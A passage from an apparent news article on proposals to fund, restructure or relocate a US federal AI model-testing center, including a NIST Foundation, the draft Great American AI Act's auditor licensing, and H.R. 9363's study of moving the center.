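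The center could also get money from sources other than Congress. IFP suggests that the Commerce Department shift money within NIST or use one of its reserve funds, and that other agencies pay the center for evaluations. It also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could fund fellowships and partnerships. The foundation could help with recruitment, but its donors might include companies whose models the center tests. As with OpenAI's gift to the UK's Alignment Project, the foundation would need to publish every gift and keep donors out of decisions about tests.

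### Licensing auditors, or leaving NIST

The most ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million for the center, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats oppose. Transformer judged in the summer that this had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

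Licensing auditors would change the center's research more than any of the other proposals. To judge whether an auditor is competent, the center would need to know whether the auditor's measurements are right. It could check by sending the same model to every auditor and comparing the results. If four auditors report that the model refuses about 70% of dangerous requests and a fifth reports 50%, the fifth probably has a problem with its method. NIST has long compared laboratories in this way, and the results could become shared standards.

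As a licensing body, the center would have to process applications, handle complaints and defend its decisions in court, so its few experts would probably spend less time on new tests. Their direct experience of frontier models might also shrink if private auditors took over the testing. The center would be separated from NIST's other scientists, although it would be in a stronger position to insist on access to models.

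Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested another model, an independent, industry-led body like the one through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The center could supply that body with test methods, or it could be left with little to do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, similarly asked what role government testing would play if AI companies hire evaluation firms, as they are encouraged to do.

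H.R. 9363 would keep the center at NIST for now but order a study of moving it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. They see a conflict between the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth and the center's concern with safety. Of the three, the Energy Department is best suited to the research because it has national security laboratories, large computers and existing agreements with AI companies. A center in the Department of War could more easily use classified data, but universities and independent testers would probably see even less of its work than they do now.
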